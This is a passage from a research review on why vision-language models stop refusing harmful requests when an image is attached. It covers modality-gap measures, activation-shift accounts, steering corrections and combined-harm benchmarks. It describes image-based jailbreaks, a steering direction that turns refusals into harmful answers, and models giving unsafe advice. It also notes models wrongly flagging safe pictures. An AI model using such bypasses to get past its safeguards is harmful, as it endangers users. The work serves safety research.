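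Results from Friedrich and colleagues are a reason for caution in interpreting such failures. They fine-tuned their image generators on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The share of unsafe outputs rose in every version. Among the versions trained on eight million images, it rose most, from 16.6% to 25.3%, in the one whose original training data contained no flagged images. That model had no safety tuning for the fine-tuning to undo, and it had seen almost no unsafe images that it could start reproducing again. The researchers tentatively suggest that it had become better at generating images, so more of its pictures were realistic enough to count as unsafe. Greater competence could likewise explain some of the harmful outputs that appear after a VLM is fine-tuned on harmless data.

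The accounts predict different results for one experiment. Researchers would pretrain two backbones, one on ordinary text and one on text with the harmful part removed, turn both into VLMs with identical safety tuning, and then disturb both in the same way. If harmful data makes safety fragile, the filtered model should keep refusing for longer. The closest existing result is in the second row of Maini and colleagues' table, where a small text model trained on filtered data refused less.

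## The view that images disturb the model's safety behaviour

Some VLMs refuse a harmful request typed as plain text but answer it when the user attaches an image, sometimes even a blank one. The weights are the same both times, so a general loss of safety training can't explain the difference. Proponents of this view think the language backbone is still trained to refuse, but the image shifts the model's internal state so that the request no longer triggers a refusal.

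This view would explain why InstructBLIP answered most harmful requests about pictures even though its developers had not changed the backbone's weights. There is good evidence that pictures put adapted models into an unusual internal state. Researchers disagree about how that state prevents a refusal and how much of the problem it accounts for.

### Two modality gaps

The term "modality gap" comes from *Mind the Gap*, by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022). In CLIP, which has one encoder for pictures and another for captions, they found all the picture vectors in one region and all the caption vectors in another, even after training. CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, and the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart.

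Liang and colleagues traced the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings to how neural networks are initialized. A deep network's outputs fall within a narrow cone, even when its weights are random and its input is noise. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, and CLIP's training objective then keeps them apart.

The gap that matters for VLM safety is between the projector's output and the backbone's own word vectors, because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder. Yang and colleagues found that picture vectors in LLaVA were more than 30 times as far from word vectors as word vectors were from each other. Liang and colleagues' explanation of the gap within CLIP may not apply here, because the projector learns from captions rather than from CLIP's objective.

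### The Modality Integration Rate

To measure the gap inside a VLM, Yang and colleagues used the Modality Integration Rate (MIR). Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, had designed it to judge image-text pretraining without the expense of fine-tuning the model first. A higher value means a larger gap:

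$$\text{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\; \omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\big)$$

Here $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the picture vectors and text vectors at layer $k$ of the backbone, which has $K$ layers. Vectors tend to get longer in deeper layers, so $\alpha_k$ rescales both sets until the average text vector has length 1. The function $\omega$ removes outliers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, then compares the two clouds of vectors:

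$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the clouds' centres, $\mu_v$ and $\mu_t$. The second compares their covariance matrices, $\Sigma_v$ and $\Sigma_t$, which describe how each cloud is spread out, and $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The distance is zero when the two clouds have the same centre and spread. MIR is the logarithm of the sum of these distances over all layers.

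The MIR score hardly depends on what the inputs contain. Huang and colleagues got similar values for pictures of people, art, landscapes and documents, and even for pictures paired with unrelated text. That makes MIR a good measure of a model, but it can't explain why the same model refuses a request with one picture and answers the same request with another.

They also found that the gap is widest in the first few layers and mostly closes by the middle of the network. The sum therefore mainly reflects the early layers, whereas Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments suggested that layers 6 to 14 matter most for refusing. A large early gap could still disturb those later layers, but MIR doesn't measure this.

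### Gap size and unsafe answers

Yang and colleagues compared the MIR of several open VLMs with their unsafe rates on HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests, each with a related photograph from the web. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that a safety classifier judged harmful. It correlated with MIR at 0.71 when MIR was measured after fine-tuning, and at 0.78 when MIR was measured after pretraining, before the models had learned to follow instructions. MIR before fine-tuning correlated with MIR after it at 0.93, so they concluded that the gap arises in pretraining and persists.

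The study describes the comparison as covering five models. With five independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about −0.46 to 0.98, and the interval for 0.78 also includes zero. Only the correlation of 0.93 is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The models are also closely related. The study lists gap values for five ordinary checkpoints: two versions each of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B, plus ShareGPT4V, which has the same architecture. Both 7B versions come from one pretrained checkpoint, with an MIR of 3.35, and both 13B versions come from another, with an MIR of 2.69, so the five models have only three pretraining values among them. The 13B models have smaller gaps, but they also have a larger backbone, which refused more unsafe text requests in Zong and colleagues' tests, so backbone size alone could produce much of the correlation.

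The listed values also weaken the claim that pretraining sets the gap. Full fine-tuning lowered the 7B model's MIR from 3.35 to 3.09, while LoRA fine-tuning raised it from 3.35 to 3.81. The 0.72 difference between the two results is slightly larger than the difference between the 7B and 13B models after pretraining.

### Narrowing the gap on purpose

Yang and colleagues then changed the gap directly, which is much better evidence. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the pretraining loss for the distance between every picture vector and every word vector of the caption:

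$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i,j} \lVert v_i - w_j \rVert^2 \qquad \text{total loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha \cdot \text{penalty}$$

Here $v_i$ is one of $m$ picture vectors and $w_j$ is one of $n$ word vectors. The weight $\alpha$ keeps the penalty from far outweighing the original loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ early in training so that the two terms were about equal, then held it fixed. The penalty applies only at the backbone's input, and fine-tuning then proceeds as usual, with no safety examples added.

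The table gives unsafe rates in percent. LLaVA-1.5-7B is the version fine-tuned with LoRA.

| Model and tests | Without ReGap | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, HADES with web photographs | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, average of seven tests | 50.4 | 44.8 |
| ShareGPT4V, average of seven tests | 39.5 | 30.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, average of three tests | 54.4 | 30.1 |

LLaVA's largest fall was 16.3 points, on the web photographs. Its backbone, Vicuna-7B, gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of the same requests without pictures, so ReGap removed a little under 40% of the difference between the two models. Averaged over all seven tests, it removed about 15%.

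For LLaVA, nearly all the improvement came on HADES, where the text of the request is openly harmful. On the four tests in which the harmful content is in the picture, unsafe rates fell by 0 to 4.5 points. This would be expected if the model still has a text safeguard that works again once the picture interferes less, since harmless text wouldn't trigger it. MiniGPT-4's larger fall is harder to interpret, because the model couldn't follow the instructions in two of the three benchmarks.

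### What the training experiment can bear

The versions with and without ReGap share a backbone, training data and fine-tuning recipe, so differences in size or general quality between model families can't explain the result. MoCa, an earlier method of narrowing the gap by Huang and colleagues, also improved safety. It uses small trainable modules to adjust the picture vectors at each layer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate on the web photographs from 68.3% to 50.8%, though its average improvement over the seven tests was only 2.4 points.

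But the penalty does more than narrow the gap, as a little algebra shows. For a single picture vector,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \lVert v_i - w_j \rVert^2 = \lVert v_i - \bar{w} \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the caption's word vectors. The constant depends only on how spread out the word vectors are, which training can't change while the backbone is frozen. Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as matching pictures and text in fine detail, but it pulls every part of the picture towards the same point. If nothing opposed it, all the picture vectors would become identical and the picture's details would vanish. The captioning loss prevents that, because the backbone needs those details to predict the caption.

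ReGap may therefore work partly by reducing the information the model receives from the picture. The model would then behave more like its text-only backbone and refuse openly harmful requests more often. Any loss of detail appears to have been small, since LLaVA's average on ten benchmarks of ordinary tasks fell from 49.6 to 48.5, and its score for questions about writing in pictures fell from 58.2 to 55.6. Researchers could separate this effect from that of moving image vectors closer to words by training another version that loses as much picture detail but keeps the vectors as far from words as before.

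The timing of the penalty also mattered. Applying it during fine-tuning left the unsafe rate on web photographs at 67.0% and sometimes made the model useless. Applying it to the first three layers or the last layer during pretraining gave a rate of about 63%. Yang and colleagues take these results as support for correcting the input during pretraining. The results also mean that penalizing the gap isn't enough by itself to restore refusals.

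### A pretraining cause without toxic data

The gap forms when developers connect the encoder to the backbone, but it seems to disturb behaviour the backbone learned in safety tuning, so it can't simply be blamed on either pretraining or safety tuning. If Yang and colleagues are right, an early stage of training makes the model less likely to refuse without teaching it anything harmful.

The gap between image and word vectors can arise without toxic captions. The pretraining loss is low whenever the image vectors make the right caption probable, however little they resemble word vectors. ReGap narrowed the gap by changing only the training objective. It used the same image-caption pairs as before, including those that Kanjula and colleagues' filters would have removed.

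Research on CLIP's own modality gap also gives no reason to blame toxic data. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several proposed causes besides random starting weights, including the loss function, mismatched image-caption pairs, too little training, and an imbalance between the information in images and captions. Filtering out hateful captions would not address any of these causes.

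The gap may also have benefits. Liang and colleagues found that widening it could improve CLIP's accuracy on some tasks, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites experiments in which narrowing it after training made performance worse. Yan, Cui and colleagues argue in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* that gaps persist even in well-aligned models and may be useful, because some visual information, such as texture, is hard to put into words. The model with the smallest gap may therefore not be the safest.

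### Three accounts of the shift

MIR describes whole sets of vectors. To study a single request, researchers usually take the activation at the last position of the input, just before the model begins its answer, and subtract the activation for a version of the request without the picture. The difference is the shift that the picture causes. Three research teams agree that this shift is large, but they give different explanations of how it prevents a refusal.

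#### Leaving the distribution of text

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a picture moves the model's internal states outside the range for which the backbone was trained. Safety training shaped the model's behaviour within the range that text produces, and it doesn't carry over to these new states. On this account, even a blank or meaningless picture can cause the problem, because the states it produces are unfamiliar to the model.

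They tested this by estimating the average shift and reversing it while the model ran, without retraining. The unsafe rate of LLaVA-7B fell from 61.53% to as low as 3.15%, which would make the shift responsible for nearly all the unsafe answers. Other teams got much weaker results with the same method. Yang and colleagues measured a fall from 68.3% to 53.1% on their web photographs. The tests and judges differed, and 3.15% was the best result from several settings.

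Reversing the whole shift also removes information about the image that the model needs. Fewer harmful answers could therefore result from reducing the image's overall influence, a problem that also affects ReGap.

#### Making harmful requests look safer

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that the shift has a consistent direction, towards the activations of harmless requests. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 using requests with pictures and text-only versions in which a caption replaced the picture, keeping the meaning roughly the same.

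Zou and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on text were about 90% accurate, while those trained and tested on requests with pictures were only about 65% accurate. When applied to requests with pictures, the text probes labelled about 95% of the harmless requests and 70% of the harmful ones as safe. Their errors were mostly harmful requests labelled safe, whereas unfamiliar inputs might have caused errors of both kinds.

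Their correction removes only the part of the shift that points towards safety:

$$\hat{x} = x - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Here $x$ is the activation with the picture, $m$ is the shift, and $s$ points from the average harmful text request to the average harmless one. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with matching pictures, this lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 45.4% to 38.0% with generated pictures, and from 69.3% to 39.7% with pictures containing writing. Scores on ordinary picture tasks barely changed.

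The first of those starting points is a problem for the account. With text alone, the same model's attack success rate was 49.2%, so the generated pictures slightly lowered it, as they did for MiniGPT-4 and ShareGPT4V. If pictures as such made harmful requests look safer, the rate should have gone up. Only pictures with writing in them raised it sharply, so reading the request from a picture may matter more than the presence of a picture.

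#### Recognising harm without refusing

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object to the data behind this account. Many of the requests had been reworded to sound harmless, leaving the picture to convey the danger. A model might answer because of the new wording rather than the picture. It might also fail to recognise the danger, since a picture can easily show a weapon but can't clearly show fraud or a breach of privacy.

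Wei and colleagues added a picture to harmful requests without changing the wording. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, the activations formed separate groups for harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. In LLaVA, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless from harmful requests, and the next separated refusals from answers. Many of the harmful answers included warnings about risk or illegality. Wei and colleagues concluded that the models recognise the harm but enter a separate state in which recognition doesn't trigger a refusal.

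The evidence that models recognise harmful requests is weaker than it appears. A probe can separate requests with openly harmful wording from harmless ones by vocabulary, whether or not the model uses that information to decide anything. The warnings in the models' answers are more persuasive, but Wei and colleagues identified them by keyword, and a model may add a stock caution to any answer about chemicals or money.

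Their correction has the same form as Zou and colleagues', but replaces $s$ with the direction from the average refused request to the average answered one. It also acts only when the shift in that direction is large. They compared all three corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using openly harmful requests with related generated pictures. The first two columns of numbers are attack success rates in percent, and MM-Vet tests ordinary questions about pictures.

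| Correction | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 80.6 | 32.1 |
| Reverse the average shift (Liu) | 73.8 | 49.2 | 15.3 |
| Remove the shift towards "safe" (Zou) | 67.2 | 44.3 | 30.0 |
| Remove the shift towards answering (Wei) | 12.2 | 12.6 | 31.6 |

Wei and colleagues' correction was by far the most effective, but that doesn't show which account is right. They defined their direction by the outcome they wanted to change, so removing it should reduce harmful answers whatever the model recognises. They also estimated the direction from HADES examples, though they left those examples out of the test.

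In the reverse test, pushing refused requests along the direction turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of them into harmful answers. The direction clearly influences whether the model refuses, but this result doesn't show whether images move the model along it by hiding the harm or by breaking the link between recognising harm and refusing.

They also covered the pictures with varying amounts of visual noise. Clearer pictures caused larger shifts towards answering and more harmful answers, as did pictures more closely related to the request. This counts against any account based only on the presence of a picture, because the picture's content matters even when the text already states the harm.

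### Results from newer models

Most of this work uses LLaVA-1.5 and related models, but *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included two newer ones. Each model received 972 harmful requests, both as text alone and as text with a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 82.0% of the text versions and 49.8% of the picture versions, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision refused 76.2% and 49.3%. Two closed models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, also refused less often with pictures, by 26 and 22 percentage points, so better training hasn't eliminated the problem.

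A possible explanation is that the picture versions are vaguer, and the models don't understand what the user wants. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort the answers that the four open models gave when they didn't refuse. Between 83% and 98% of these answers dealt at least partly with the harmful purpose, so the models had mostly understood the requests. This doesn't show recognition in Wei and colleagues' sense, because a model can understand a request for a fake sick note without representing it as harmful.

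Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism is intact but that pictures can keep harmful requests from triggering it. Part of their evidence is that a direction in activation space, learned from text, can still make the models refuse requests with pictures. They estimated how far along this direction an activation must lie before a model refuses. For Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests passed this threshold, compared with 42.6% of harmful requests with pictures. For Llama-3.2-Vision, the figures were 89.0% and 51.9%.

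The lost refusals have been described as a failure to cross an existing boundary, but that boundary had to be estimated separately for text and pictures because the push needed to produce a refusal was different. Although the direction carries over from text to pictures, some of the lost refusals could therefore come from a different threshold, and not only from where the harmful requests fall along that direction.

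### What would separate the accounts

Zhang and colleagues' direction runs from harmless requests to harmful ones that the model refused. It mixes harm with refusal, so a shift along it is equally compatible with Zou's account and Wei's. A decisive experiment would measure the two separately. Researchers would train one probe to distinguish harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones, regardless of how the model responds, and another to distinguish refused from answered requests that are equally harmful. They would then take requests that a model refuses as text, add pictures without changing the wording, and compare each probe's readings with and without the pictures.

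| Account | Harm probe after adding the picture | Refusal probe | Correction that should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Unreliable, with errors in both directions | Unreliable | Returning the whole state to the range of text |
| Zou | Harmful requests read as harmless | Falls as a result | Restoring the harm reading |
| Wei | Still reads harmful requests as harmful | Falls anyway | Restoring the refusal reading only |

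The last column matters most, because probes can pick up information that the model doesn't use. If raising only the harm reading restored refusals, that would favour Zou and colleagues. If it had no effect but raising the refusal reading restored them, that would favour Wei and colleagues.

Zou's and Wei's accounts may each be right about different requests. If someone types a request for a forged sick note and attaches a photograph of fruit, the harm is clear from the text, so a model that complies has probably represented the request as harmful but failed to refuse it. If the text asks only for "one of these" and the photograph shows the doctor's letterhead, the model may never have represented the request as harmful. If so, the same experiment should support Wei and colleagues when the wording is openly harmful, and Zou and colleagues when only the picture conveys the harm.

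## The view that harm arises from combining harmless parts

Some unsafe answers can't be explained by an image disrupting a refusal, because the text alone wouldn't have triggered one. Suppose a pedestrian photographs a red light at a crossing and asks a VLM, "Can I cross now?" A sensible model wouldn't refuse the question as text, and the photo is harmless too, but the answer "Yes, go ahead" could get the pedestrian killed.

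This is combined harm, which arises from an image and a request that are each harmless alone. If $J$ is a safety judgement, $T$ the text and $I$ the image, then

$$J(T) = \text{safe} \qquad J(I) = \text{safe} \qquad J(T, I) = \text{unsafe}$$

People who hold this view think models give harmful answers because they fail to relate the picture to the request. This can happen even if a model has kept its safety training and learned nothing toxic. A good reply is often a warning rather than a refusal. For example, a pedestrian needs to be told that the light is red.

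### Why separate checks let it through

A filter that checks the text and the picture separately, and blocks the input if either looks dangerous, would pass the question "Can I cross now?" with a picture of a red light. The question is fine at a green light, and people may send a picture of a red light just to ask what the signal means, so the filter can't block either one on its own, and making either check more accurate wouldn't help.

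Adding up two suspicion scores doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose drivers ask "Can I turn left?" or "Can I turn right?" and attach a photograph of a sign that forbids one of the two turns. Let $a$ be the score for the question, $b$ the score for the sign and $t$ the level above which the filter blocks. The filter needs

$$a_{\text{left}} + b_{\text{no left}} > t \qquad a_{\text{right}} + b_{\text{no right}} > t$$

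$$a_{\text{left}} + b_{\text{no right}} \le t \qquad a_{\text{right}} + b_{\text{no left}} \le t$$

The two sums in the top row add up to more than $2t$. The two in the bottom row contain the same four scores but add up to at most $2t$, so no scores can satisfy both rows. A filter has to process the question and the sign together to get all four cases right.

Commercial filters let such inputs through. In *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) ran SIUO, their benchmark of combined harm, through the filters on two closed models. GPT-4V's filter rated 94.76% of the inputs safe, and Gemini's rated 95.96% as negligible in harm. The researchers wanted high figures because they were checking that the parts were harmless.

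### Three failures

A model that tells the pedestrian to cross at a red light may have failed in one of three ways. It may not have detected the red light (a perception failure), it may have detected the light but not classified crossing as unsafe (a judgement failure), or it may have classified crossing as unsafe and still told the pedestrian to cross (a response failure). A better vision encoder might fix the perception failure but would not fix the other two.

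An unsafe answer looks the same in all three cases, so a benchmark that scores only answers, such as SIUO, can't distinguish them. SIUO's main set has 167 human-written test cases in nine areas, from self-harm to privacy. One involves flying a kite near power lines. Human judges rated the answers of 15 models, and 13 of the models gave safe answers less than half the time. GPT-4V did best, at 53.29%, and the median of the other models was 23.65%.

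Closed models took the top three places. Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that developers of open models often safety-tune only the language part, but their experiment didn't test this. They also found it hard to automatically produce cases where harmless parts combine to cause harm. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions for an extra set, and only 102 passed review.

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pairs every request with a safe and an unsafe picture. Its benchmark, MSSBench, has 1,960 image-and-request pairs, of which 1,200 are chat questions and 760 are household instructions for a robot. In one example, a user asks how to practise running, with a picture of either a clear path or the edge of a cliff. The table shows the percentage of chat questions that each model handled correctly.

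| Model | Safe picture | Unsafe picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 99.1 | 1.7 | 50.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 96.5 | 3.8 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 98.8 | 19.8 | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 94.8 | 43.5 | 69.2 |

The open models helped almost regardless of the picture, so their averages are no better than a coin toss would give.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues asked models to classify the user's intention as safe or unsafe instead of answering. Every model did better, though all became more likely to flag safe situations. Adding a human-written description of the picture helped further, and it helped open models most, which points to perception failures. But open models sometimes mentioned the decisive detail in their own captions, yet ignored it when they judged the same picture without writing a caption first.

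On the household tasks, Zhou and colleagues measured the steps separately for two closed models, which they had set up to look for the important detail before judging. Claude's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 76.3% when the researchers told it which detail to check, and to 83.6% when they also told it what the picture showed there. GPT-4o's rose from 69.0% to 82.2% and then to 87.1%. Finding the right detail was therefore a bigger problem than recognising it, and both models still made errors even with both pieces of information.

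### VLSU

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 8,187 real photographs paired with requests. Human annotators separately labelled the photograph, the request and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers harmful topics in an educational or informative setting. The models also had to label the combination, so the main results do not cover failures in how models respond to the requests.

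Accuracy was about 90% or higher when the photograph, the request and the combination were all clearly unsafe, but fell to between 20% and 55% when a model had to consider photograph and request together. This breakdown covers only five of the 17 models. The group in which two safe parts make an unsafe whole is also small. Palaskar and colleagues list 126 comparisons between annotators for it, and most items had three annotators, which implies roughly 40 items. A score of 50% on 40 items has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the gap from 90% is far too large to be chance, but a ranking of the models on this group would be unreliable.

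In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had correctly labelled the photograph and the request separately. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that the models understood each part but couldn't combine them. That goes a little too far, because a model can correctly label a picture of a red light "safe" without noticing that the light is red. Some of the 34% may therefore be perception failures. The figure also covers errors on every kind of combination, including harmless ones that a model flagged.

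### Hazards that models could see

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, dealt with this problem by asking models about the decisive detail. Their benchmark, SSU-Bench, consists of near-identical pairs with one safe and one unsafe member. In each of the 57 text pairs, the picture stays the same and one word of the request changes. For example, the user asks to stand either "behind" or "beyond" a railing above a cliff. In each of the 60 image pairs, the request stays the same and the pictures differ in only one region, typically under 3% of the image. One of these pairs shows the crossing, with the light red in only one picture.

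Every image pair also has a perception question, such as "Is the traffic light red?" The researchers put this to the model separately from the safety question, which asked for "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it wasn't. The benchmarks therefore measure different failures:

| Benchmark | What it scores | Failures it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SIUO | Written answers | All three, mixed together |
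| MSSBench | Written answers, plus variants that ask for a verdict or describe the picture | All three; the variants partly separate them |
| VLSU | Safety labels, plus refusals by two models | Perception and judgement, mixed; the refusals add response failures |
| SSU-Bench | Perception answers and yes-or-no verdicts | Perception and judgement, separately |

The results for the 60 image pairs show how often models could see a hazard and still misjudge it.

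| Number of pairs | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception question right for both pictures | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety verdict right for both pictures | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe picture judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard seen | 19 | 30 | 12 |

Together the models missed 78 hazards, and in 61 of those cases they answered the perception question correctly. The right answer for an unsafe picture was always "Yes", but a tendency to say yes explains little of this result, because in 54 of the 61 cases the model also correctly answered "No" for the safe picture.

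Gemma-3 is an awkward case for this view. Two human annotators had found every part harmless on its own, but Gemma-3 often did not. It rejected 22 of the safe pictures and classified 23 of the unsafe pictures as unsafe even with no request attached.

The perception question also names the hazard. "Is the traffic light red?" directs the model to the light, whereas "Can I cross now?" doesn't mention it. The 61 cases show that the models could detect the hazard, but not whether they took it into account when judging the request. The researchers had to examine the models' internals to find out.

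### How a verdict forms

They used activation patching, which near-identical pairs make unusually precise because most positions in one input have an exact counterpart in the other. They copied activations from the safe input into the run on the unsafe one and measured how much of the safe verdict came back:

$$R = \frac{\tilde{P}_{\text{unsafe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

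$P_{\text{safe}}$ and $P_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict for the two inputs, and $\tilde{P}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the probability for the unsafe input after patching. $R$ is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the safe verdict.

The verdict forms in three stages:

- In the early layers, it depends on the part of the picture that shows the light. Patching the edited region gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.02 for the same number of random positions in the picture.
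- In the middle layers, it depends on the text after the picture, which includes "Can I cross now?" Recovery there peaked at between 0.59 and 0.94. The text is identical in both inputs, so its activations can differ only because it has taken in information from the picture.
- Between 54% and 70% of the way through the network, depending on the model, the verdict passes to the last position before the answer. Patching that position recovered at most 0.03 before this point and at least 0.91 after it.

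Text pairs went through the same stages, with the changed word in place of the edited region, and reached the last position within one layer of the image pairs.

By blocking attention between positions, the researchers confirmed that the picture influences the verdict mostly through the words that follow it. When they stopped the last position from attending directly to the picture, at least 92% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. When they stopped the text from attending to the picture, only 24% to 56% remained.

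The researchers also looked for what the last position encodes at the handoff. They took the $N$ pairs that a model judged correctly and averaged the difference between the last-position activations $a$ for the safe and unsafe inputs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( a_j^{\text{safe}} - a_j^{\text{unsafe}} \right)$$

Adding this direction to an unsafe input changed its verdict to safe. A direction computed only from image pairs also worked on text pairs, and vice versa. Removing the direction from the layers around the handoff left at most 28% of the difference between the verdicts, while removing random directions left nearly all of it.

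Such a direction might encode only the word "Yes". To check, the researchers reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe. In the two models that could follow the reversed instruction, adding the original direction still pushed the verdict towards safe in 110 of 112 pairs. The direction therefore seems to represent safety itself, but both kinds of pair involve combined harm, so the result doesn't show that models judge openly harmful text in the same way.

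### Where the hazard gets lost

In 59 of the 61 cases, the model judged both pictures safe although it could detect the hazard. In the other two, it got both verdicts wrong. Activations inside the edited region changed as much in these cases as in pairs that the model judged correctly, but activations in the text after the picture moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe". When the researchers asked the perception question about the same pictures, the shift in the text was 75% to 85% of normal.

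So information about the light's colour reaches the words when the question is about colour, but mostly doesn't when the question is whether crossing is safe. In most of these cases, little information about the red light reached the stage where the model could conclude that crossing is dangerous, so the judgement failure began before that stage.

If that is right, making the text attend more to the hazard should help. For each position in the picture, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues calculated how strongly it would push the text towards "unsafe". They then multiplied the text's attention weights to the top 10% of positions by 32, without retraining. They chose the settings on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. The table gives the totals for the three models.

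| Change | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) | Image pairs judged correctly (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66 |
| More attention to positions that push towards "unsafe" | 32 | 93 |
| More attention to the whole picture | 12 | 77 |
| Stricter cut-off for "safe" | 18 | 78 |

The attention change caused 15 new false alarms on 142 safe pictures, and the stricter cut-off caused 12, so a greater tendency to flag pictures doesn't alone explain the improvement. The method directs the model's attention to things that resemble known hazards, and it needs labelled examples to identify them. Increasing attention to the whole picture recovered only 12 hazards.

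The same change, with no adjustment, raised the number of MSSBench chat pairs, out of 600, that each model judged correctly from 107 to 137 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 72 to 187 for InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 for Gemma-3. All three still misjudged more than half.

The benchmark's small size limits these results. The 78 missed hazards come from three models judging the same 60 pairs, so they are not 78 independent cases, and the patching results for image pairs rest on the 15 to 28 pairs that each model judged correctly. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues wrote 46 more text pairs after settling their methods and found the same stages and direction. They did not repeat this check with new image pairs, although the claim about lost hazards depends on image pairs.

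### From a verdict to an answer

The researchers also tested ordinary answers, since the pedestrian doesn't tell the model to act as a safety classifier and reply with one word. They removed that instruction and let the models respond freely to the image pairs. Between 42% and 53% of the answers contained a warning. Pushing the activations towards "unsafe" along the verdict direction raised that to between 60% and 82%, while pushing them the same distance in random directions gave 46% to 48%. Gemma-3 had called a cracked helmet a good choice for mountain biking, but after its activations were pushed towards "unsafe", it told the user not to wear it.

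The verdict direction therefore also influences written answers. But the count combines safe and unsafe pictures, so some of the added warnings may be about pictures that needed none. The researchers also traced the three stages only for yes-or-no answers, and a model may never form a safety verdict while writing a helpful reply.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, instead read 200 unsafe answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, half to SIUO and half to VLSBench, which pairs harmless text with pictures that are often harmful. In 37% of the answers, the model ignored the risky detail. In the other 63%, it responded to the detail without recognising the danger, as when it identified an object as a firearm and gave tips for swapping its parts. These latter answers fit the finding that models miss many hazards they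 can see, but fit less well with the idea that the hazard never reaches the text, because they discuss it. An answer that leaves out a detail doesn't prove that the model failed to see it.

There is the least evidence about response failures. Palaskar and colleagues found that Gemini-1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe combinations when instructed to stress harmlessness, but 53.9% when instructed to stress helpfulness. The pictures and requests were the same, so the model could evidently recognise the danger in many of the combinations it failed to refuse. But about nine in ten of VLSU's unsafe combinations contain a request that is unsafe by itself, so this result is little evidence about cases like the pedestrian example. It remains unclear how often a model recommends an action it judges unsafe when the harm comes from the combination.

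### Would better reasoning close the gap?

If models fail to relate the parts, telling them to do so step by step should help. Palaskar and colleagues had five models describe the photograph, summarise the request, assess the two together and then choose a label. They measured the effect with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. GPT-4o rose from 45.8 to 54.4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 42.3 to 51.4, but three stronger models changed by about a point or less. The best score was 65.3, compared with 91.0 for people.

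On a simpler version of VLSU with only two labels, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are trained to reason, both scored 74.6, while the best model without such training scored 65.7. Training to reason doesn't guarantee a high score, however, since the open reasoning model GLM-4.1V scored 51.9. These scores cover all of VLSU, so they don't show how much reasoning helps with harm that arises from combining harmless parts.

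Newer open models still have this problem when they must answer immediately. On SSU-Bench, Gemma-4-26B could see 25 of the 32 hazards that its verdicts missed, and Muse Glimmer could see 22 of 24. Muse Glimmer can write out its reasoning before it answers, but Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues set it up to reply immediately so that they could read the verdict from a single position. If a model first wrote "the light is red", its verdict could draw directly on that text. Running SSU-Bench with reasoning switched on would test whether this helps.

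### Would targeted safety tuning?

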